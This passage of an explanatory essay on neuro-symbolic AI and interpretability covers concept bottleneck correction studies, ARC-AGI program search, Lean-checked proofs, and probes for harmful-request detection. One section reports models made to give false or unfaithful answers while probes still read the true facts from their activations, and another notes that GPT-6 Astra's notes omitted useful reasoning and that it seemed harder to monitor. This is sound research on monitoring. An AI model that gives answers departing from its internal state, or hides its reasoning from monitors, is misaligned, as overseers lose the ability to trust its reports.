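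Getting the concepts right can also reduce accuracy. On real dashcam images, concept labels lowered DeepProbLog's action score by 3 points but raised its concept score by 22, which seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to read the concepts.

Side channels and concept vectors can win back lost accuracy, but then the named concepts no longer account for the whole answer.

### The computing cost of exact logic

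Systems with neural predicates also need more computing time, because they add up the probabilities of every combination of concept values that leads to an answer. This calculation is called weighted model counting. The "models" are the combinations that satisfy the rule, and the weights are their probabilities. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.9 for `red_light` and 0.2 for `pedestrian_in_path`, three combinations make the car stop:

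| `red_light` | `pedestrian_in_path` | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Total | | 0.92 |

Each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of possible combinations, so 40 concepts have about a trillion. Marra and colleagues note that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. No known algorithm performs exact weighted model counting quickly in every case.

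Many rules allow a shortcut. If there are 40 independent reasons to stop, the chance that at least one is present is 1 minus the product of their chances of being absent, which takes about 40 multiplications. Programs search for such shortcuts by compiling a rule into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. A small circuit is quick to evaluate, but for some rules the circuit grows exponentially.

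Researchers therefore often use approximations. A method called EXAL samples some of the combinations that fit the label and reweights them, so it doesn't have to list them all. Other methods keep a lower and an upper bound on the answer and narrow the gap as they search. Suppose a search has found combinations with a total probability of 0.70 that make the car stop, and others with a total of 0.25 that let it drive on. The probability of stopping must then be between 0.70 and 0.75. If the car stops whenever the probability is above 0.5, the search can end at this point.

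A-NeSI instead trains neural networks to predict the result of the calculation. Repeated questions then take little compute, but another opaque network replaces steps that a person could have followed. Bounds seem better for interpretability, since they are still guaranteed to be right about the rule. A third option, KLay, keeps the exact calculation and rearranges the circuit to run faster on graphics processors, though this doesn't make a huge circuit smaller.

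Marra and colleagues warn against concluding that symbolic methods can't scale, because sometimes the problem itself is hard. Planning routes for 500 vans, for example, is difficult for any method, and a network that answers instantly may be giving a worse answer.

### Where symbols help

Symbols are most useful when there is little data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told *Nature* that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and that the combined system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, it still reaches 92 per cent. In the 1990s, KBANN also had an advantage on DNA data when examples were scarce, but lost it once they were plentiful.

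Symbolic rules can also help with problems longer than those in the training data. Marra and colleagues cite systems that learned to add short numbers and then added longer ones better than purely neural systems did, and others that learned to sort short lists and then sorted long ones. This makes sense because the rule for adding digits and carrying a 1 is the same in every column. The network still has to read the digits, though. If it reads each digit correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all 40 digits of two 20-digit numbers correctly only about 67 per cent of the time.

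A third use of symbolic structure is to enforce constraints on an answer. Someone designing a protein may need certain amino acids at certain positions, a limit on the number of each kind, and a particular electric charge. If a network meets each of ten such requirements 90 per cent of the time, independently, it will meet all ten in only about 35 per cent of its designs. A symbolic solver can search for designs that meet all of them, and Marra and colleagues note that some solvers handle problems with millions of variables.

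These advantages depend on having the right rules. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told *Nature* that symbolic knowledge loses accuracy in subjects with many exceptions. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 that now holds more than 25 million hand-written statements, includes rules of thumb such as "people love their children", which isn't true of everyone. Marra and colleagues similarly say that constraints can make a system worse if they are wrong or too strict.

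### A purely symbolic program on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark was supposed to favour neither symbolic nor neural methods. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and each puzzle has too few examples for ordinary network training.

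Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried the puzzles with AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If every shape moves one square to the right, for example, an instruction to shift everything right is short and makes no errors, so it beats a long list of what happens to each square. AlexNot improves its candidates by an evolutionary search guided by built-in pattern detectors, and people can read every step.

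AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. The top three entries in the previous year's contest scored 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AlexNot was about level with third place, though on different puzzles, and Case and Danger estimate that it was over 5,000 times cheaper. They also combined it with NVARC, the winning neural system, and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two systems solved partly different puzzles.

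The test suits AlexNot in that a designer knows which concepts to build in. All the test's rules use a few basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts needed for driving.

Neural systems have since moved far ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the best scored 91.25 per cent. Even a small network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, more than the combined scores of AlexNot and NVARC. AlexNot is still very cheap, but that doesn't make up for the 87 per cent of puzzles it fails to solve. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that neural networks should contain more symbolic AI, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

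### Language models that write programs

Some of the systems that overtook AlexNot also search for programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model with 176 billion weights write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage revises their answers. The system ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors, whereas AlexNot processes 240 puzzles in under five minutes. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, so the written programs do not account for all of it.

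Gary Marcus considers language models that call a Python interpreter a victory for neuro-symbolic AI. He argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that the interpreter is a symbolic system, so a model that calls one is neuro-symbolic. He quotes François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, to support this definition, and notes that Grok 4 did much better on a hard exam when it could use tools. Geoffrey Hinton had told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress came from data and not from "people putting programs inside".

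The definition is reasonable but very broad. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a logic solver. Sutton's supporters can also answer that the model writes the programs, so nobody has built in knowledge of the task. ARC Prize reports that one winning team in a 2026 contest, whose agent writes code, found that hand-crafted tools made the agent worse. The team credited the agent's gains to better base models and the ability to process images.

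That contest used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without rules or a stated goal. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing language models write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from about 13 to 95 per cent. Part of this gain may not come from the symbolic programs. In the same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled just from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues also reran the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result.

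By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without being made to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but added that little was known about how the system works and that it appeared to be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

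The scores are a reason to be cautious about treating those notes as a full account of the model's thinking. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard test, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6 per cent on a second version that also preserves reasoning outsiders can't read and condenses long conversations. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent on the two versions. The notes therefore left out something useful, although the test doesn't show how much of it was reasoning about the game and how much was ordinary record-keeping.

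### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest combination of networks and symbols so far has come from mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof used a language model to guide a search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For example, given `red_light` and the rule that `red_light` implies `must_stop`, Lean accepts the conclusion `must_stop` and rejects `pedestrian_in_path`, which does not follow. The model can therefore make bad guesses without making the final proof invalid. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) took the result as a sign that AI was heading toward such combinations.

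Two years later, the same combination produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

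Marcus's side can cite this proof because people can trust the network's result thanks to a symbolic system that checked it, using definitions and rules that are explicit symbols of the most traditional kind. Sutton's side can also cite it, because the ability to find the proof came from a large trained network, and Lean, much like the rules of chess, determines which steps are legal without suggesting which are good. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the system, the network that searches for a proof and the symbolic system that checks it.

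Mathematics also avoids most of the difficulty with names. A symbol in Lean has an exact definition, so people can read a theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on to check that it is the theorem they wanted. `red_light` has no such definition in terms of pixels. Lean can prove that a car must stop if the light is red, but it can't check whether a camera image shows a red light.

The symbols are in the finished proof and in the program that checks it, and neither describes Claude's activations. Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from a person or from a network that worked in a completely different way. The checked proof therefore gives mathematicians excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but no information about how the network found the proof.

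Even the proof may be hard to understand. Nobody can carefully read 17 million lines, and a later version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked by computer, still has 76,000. A computer can check every step, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true has to find the main ideas among them.

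## Do symbolic accounts help people check and correct a system?

A symbolic account of a network may be useful even if it isn't the only correct one. Marra and colleagues mention three uses for explanations: diagnosing failures, improving a system, and knowing when to rely on it. Researchers can test these uses by checking whether an account lets people predict, catch or repair an error they would otherwise miss. A fair test must also compare the account with a simpler alternative, such as the system's answer without its concepts, or an ordinary probe.

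### Corrections by a simulated user

In many correction experiments on concept bottleneck models, a program rather than a person compares the model's concepts with the labels in the dataset, replaces some of the wrong ones, and recalculates the answer. *Measuring What Matters* measures the benefit as the gain in accuracy under a fixed limit on corrections per case. If a model grades 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, and 86 after up to two corrections on each, the benefit is 6 percentage points.

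*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that corrections raised accuracy from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on the 200 bird species. Out of every 1,000 bird photographs, the corrections fixed about 143 wrong answers but made about 76 right answers wrong. As a control, the researchers scrambled which label went with which concept while keeping the number of concepts per image the same. They concluded that the gain comes from the match between names and concepts, not just from raising some of the model's numbers.

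The order of the corrections matters too. Suppose a car's score for "stop" is 4 × `red_light` + 3 × `pedestrian_in_path`. A scene contains both, and the model gives `red_light` 0.9 and `pedestrian_in_path` 0.1. Correcting `red_light` to 1 adds only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the score, while correcting `pedestrian_in_path` to 1 adds 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. A user who began with the largest weight would therefore make the less useful correction first. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), correcting concepts in an order that took their current values into account fixed errors with fewer corrections than ordering them by weight alone. However, that experiment used only images that the model had got wrong, and a real user doesn't know which images those are.

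Some simulations give the user even more help. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that turns an image into a caption and then classifies the caption. For the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong, the researchers added one typical concept of the right class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on flowers. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the words in the caption, but it is little evidence about whether people could correct the system. A user would need to know the right class to choose the concept, and would then have no need for the classifier.

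The bird dataset has a similar problem. Its concept labels describe species rather than individual photographs, so a photograph of a bird from behind can have the label "striped breast". A program that used these labels to correct concepts would mark stripes as present where no person could see them. Each correction would also give information about the species.

### Corrections by people

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with a total of 705 people. They note that most earlier studies assessed whether concept explanations were clear or informative, but did not measure whether they improved people's decisions.

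In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow was in a photograph. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of help. Each task had six concepts, including "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. The researchers checked by hand that the birds' concepts were visible.

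| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts along with the model's answer improved by 2 to 4 points more than people who saw only the answer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For the birds, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while people who saw only the answer did not. That doesn't show that concepts help more than the answer alone, which is the comparison that matters here. Every group that saw concepts was also only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

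The clearest benefit was in catching mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. With the birds, concepts may have had the opposite effect. The reported averages imply that when the model was wrong, people with no help were right about 69 per cent of the time and people who saw fixed concepts only about 50 per cent. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but one possible explanation is that a list of plausible reasons made a wrong answer more convincing.

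People were more likely to change a concept that was wrong than one that was right. In the bird task, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. That left two-thirds of the errors in place, whereas a simulated user can correct every one. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy on the birds rose to 86 per cent. This was better than with the answer alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

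This result is the main support for their conclusion that interactive concepts can work better than an unexplained answer, but it is fragile. People who change concepts may be more careful in general, so leaving out the others undoes the random assignment. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, so carefulness is unlikely to fully explain the result. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard for people, the concepts are easy to see, and people use the controls. It is easier to agree on whether a chest is striped than on whether an email creates "time pressure", which is a matter of opinion.

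Concepts did not raise people's trust in the model. Among people who changed concepts, agreement that the model could outperform a human novice was slightly lower than among people who saw only its answer. The model was wrong one time in five, so this lower trust may be an improvement.

A smaller pair of experiments helps explain why accurate corrections can fail. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each, with a model that was right on 70 per cent of them. Seven participants made 93 changes in total to the model's concepts. These changes generally kept or improved the concepts' accuracy, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, so most didn't make it more accurate. Participants who changed concepts were right 78.6 per cent of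 the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't.

Furby and colleagues think the model and the doctors weighed the concepts differently. If a doctor considers an irregular border decisive but the model gives it almost no weight, correcting that concept barely changes the model's prediction. Concept leakage could have a similar effect, because a concept's score may carry information beyond the named concept.

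The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82 per cent of images where they changed nothing and 66 per cent of images where they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts keeps people from trusting the model too much. A simpler explanation is that the doctors changed concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of good moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had only about 13 people, so neither result is certain, but the pattern resembles that in Bogani and colleagues'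 much larger study. People seem to benefit mostly from a concept bottleneck model's answers and from reading its concepts, and correcting the concepts adds much less than the simulations suggest.

### Statements read from a model's activations

When a system has no built-in symbols, people first need a way to extract them from its internals. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that produce whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy". Each of their texts gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

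The first of the method's two steps uses ordinary linear probes to detect single words. The probe for countries assigns each country a direction in the activations. At every word of the text, it outputs the country whose direction best matches the activations, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Other probes do the same for names, occupations and foods. For a text about Greg and Laura, this step might find "Greg", "Laura", "Italy" and "Japan", but not who lives where.

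In the second step, Feng and colleagues solve this binding problem by comparing the markers that language models add to the activations of items that belong together. Suppose the marker is (1, 0) for "Greg", (0, 1) for "Laura" and (0.9, 0.2) for "Italy". Multiplying two markers entry by entry and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 0.9 for "Italy" and "Greg" and 0.2 for "Italy" and "Laura", so the method outputs "Greg lives in Italy".

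To find the directions that carry these markers, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's markers, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of changes, one to a name and one to a country, that together restored the right answer. About 50 of the 5,120 directions were enough. Swapping two names' activations along only these directions also swapped the model's answers about who lived where, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

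The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences. They then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories, and compared them with simply asking the model questions about the text. They repeated the test after adding a misleading instruction that made the model's answers unreliable. The table gives the share of texts for which all six facts were right:

| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Asking the misled model | Probes in the misled model |
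|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The probes were less accurate than the model's answers in normal conditions, but their accuracy barely changed when the answers became unfaithful. Getting all six facts right is also a strict standard. A more lenient score divides the number of statements that appear in both the probes' list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. The probes scored 0.90 on the stories by this measure. One wrong statement out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71, so the probes averaged less than one mistake per story.

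In a second test, the researchers trained the model to give false answers about the Spanish stories. Its answers then scored 0 on the lenient measure, while the probes scored 0.68. In a third test, the model's answers followed stereotypes about men's and women's jobs even when the text contradicted them. The probes were less biased than the answers but not free of bias, so stereotypes seem to affect how the model internally links people to their attributes as well as how it answers.

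The symbolic form was useful here because its binding step combines the words found by plain probes into statements. Feng and colleagues tested this step by replacing the 50 directions with random ones. The probes then never got all six facts right, and their lenient score on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. That is the score for three correct statements out of six, which is what one would expect from finding all the right words and guessing whom they belong to. Using a plain probe for each complete statement would need far more training because 60 names and 14 countries, for instance, make 840 possible statements but are only 74 words.

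The conditions were easy, however. The probes recognize only a fixed list of words and assign the relation by word type, so they report any country linked to Greg as the place where he lives. They would presumably still report that Greg lives in Italy if the text said he had just left. With three people in the text, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third. All six facts also appear in the text, where a person or an unaffected model could read them. The probes would be more valuable for detecting things a model represents that nobody has written down, such as a goal, but Feng and colleagues didn't test those.

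### Rules applied to features

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, go a step further and apply rules to what they read out. They use labelled examples to find sparse autoencoder features that are more active on words for a concept, such as "bridge", than on other words. When the features for a concept exceed a threshold, the system treats the concept as a true statement. A logic program then applies rules that people have written, such as

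`bridge` and `san_francisco` and `usa` → `golden_gate_bridge`

and keeps going until nothing new follows. Finally, the system can add a direction to the model's activations to push its output towards the conclusion.

One test used puzzles about invented creatures. The puzzle might establish that Alex is a lempus and ask whether it is true that Alex is not fast. The rules provide a chain:

`lempus` → `vumpus` → `shumpus` → `impus` → `zumpus` → not `fast`

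The answer is "true". Guessing is right half the time, and longer chains are harder for most language models:

| System | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

The gain is large, but most of it probably comes from the logic program. Helff and colleagues gave that program the rules in logical form, while the models in the table had to work from English. In a separate comparison, they gave a version of Llama the same structured rules without the program, and it still did no better than guessing. Once the program has the rules, it can handle a five-step chain as easily as a one-step chain. The language model only has to supply the concepts in the question and output "true" or "false" at the end. A person can follow every step of the chain and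 correct a bad rule, which is useful, but the chain explains how the logic program reached its answer, not how Llama reasons. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the comparison is little evidence about current ones.

Another test depended more on reading the activations. The system had to work out a train's country from the colours of its cars, some of which were described indirectly, as in "painted like a tomato". The original sparse autoencoder features for colours missed all of these comparisons, while ActivationReasoning detected 93 per cent of them in Llama. The system's accuracy in identifying countries rose from 30 to 63 per cent. A version of Llama that wrote out its reasoning several times and took the most common answer reached 84 per cent without any symbols added to its activations, but it used thousands of times as much text.

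The country rules also show how easily a symbolic description can leave something out. The rule for France requires blue, white and red, and the rule for the Netherlands requires red, white and blue. These rules are equivalent because an ordinary "and" ignores order. The system usually told the two countries apart, so it must have used the order of the cars, which the rules as written don't express.

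Helff and colleagues also tested whether the system could flag unsafe text in 14 categories, such as privacy violations. The score averages accuracy on unsafe and safe examples, so guessing gets 50 per cent. A baseline using sparse autoencoder features got 57.9 per cent, and ActivationReasoning got between 73.4 and 83.0 per cent. The best version represented each category by a small decision tree of features. The logical rules in this test only classed text in any of the categories as unsafe, so most of the gain must come from better detectors for the categories. Helff and colleagues did not compare these detectors with plain linear probes, so the experiment can't show whether the features were needed.

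### Plain probes on a practical task

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the missing comparison on a related task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on some kinds of request and tested them on others, including requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new kinds because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up coincidences in the training data than a linear probe, which can use every number in the activations.

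Instead, the linear probe did better on the new kinds of request, where it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

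Part of the reason is that the autoencoders lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's ranking score on the new kinds of request fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoders didn't learn the right ones. Coincidences in the data may also have features of their own, in which case using only a few features doesn't protect against them.

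After this result and several negative results from other groups, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not conclude that they were useless. One task can't settle whether they are useful, but detecting harmful requests is the kind of job people want interpretability for, and the other method did it almost perfectly. That method needs fewer resources and describes only the property it detects.

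Work by other groups mostly agrees. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from about the same time, reports that autoencoder features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers leave open the possibility that future autoencoders will be more useful. The later tests by Korznikov and colleagues also agree with the earlier findings, since partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones.

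Some positive results for feature detectors depend on comparing them with a weak probe. Suppose the only sign of a harmful request is a word near the start of a long message. A detector that takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the message will find it, while a linear probe that uses only the last word may not. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reports that the detector's advantage shrinks when the probe also uses the whole message. The survey also notes that studies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't explain every disagreement between them.

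*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. A linear probe also can't detect a problem that nobody has thought of.

Smith and colleagues found their autoencoders useful for noticing flaws in their data. One of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A linear probe could have learned to rely on question marks and still scored well on similar data. The team removed this difference and others like it before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. However,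 another group found similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe, although this method leaves people to work out what the texts have in common.
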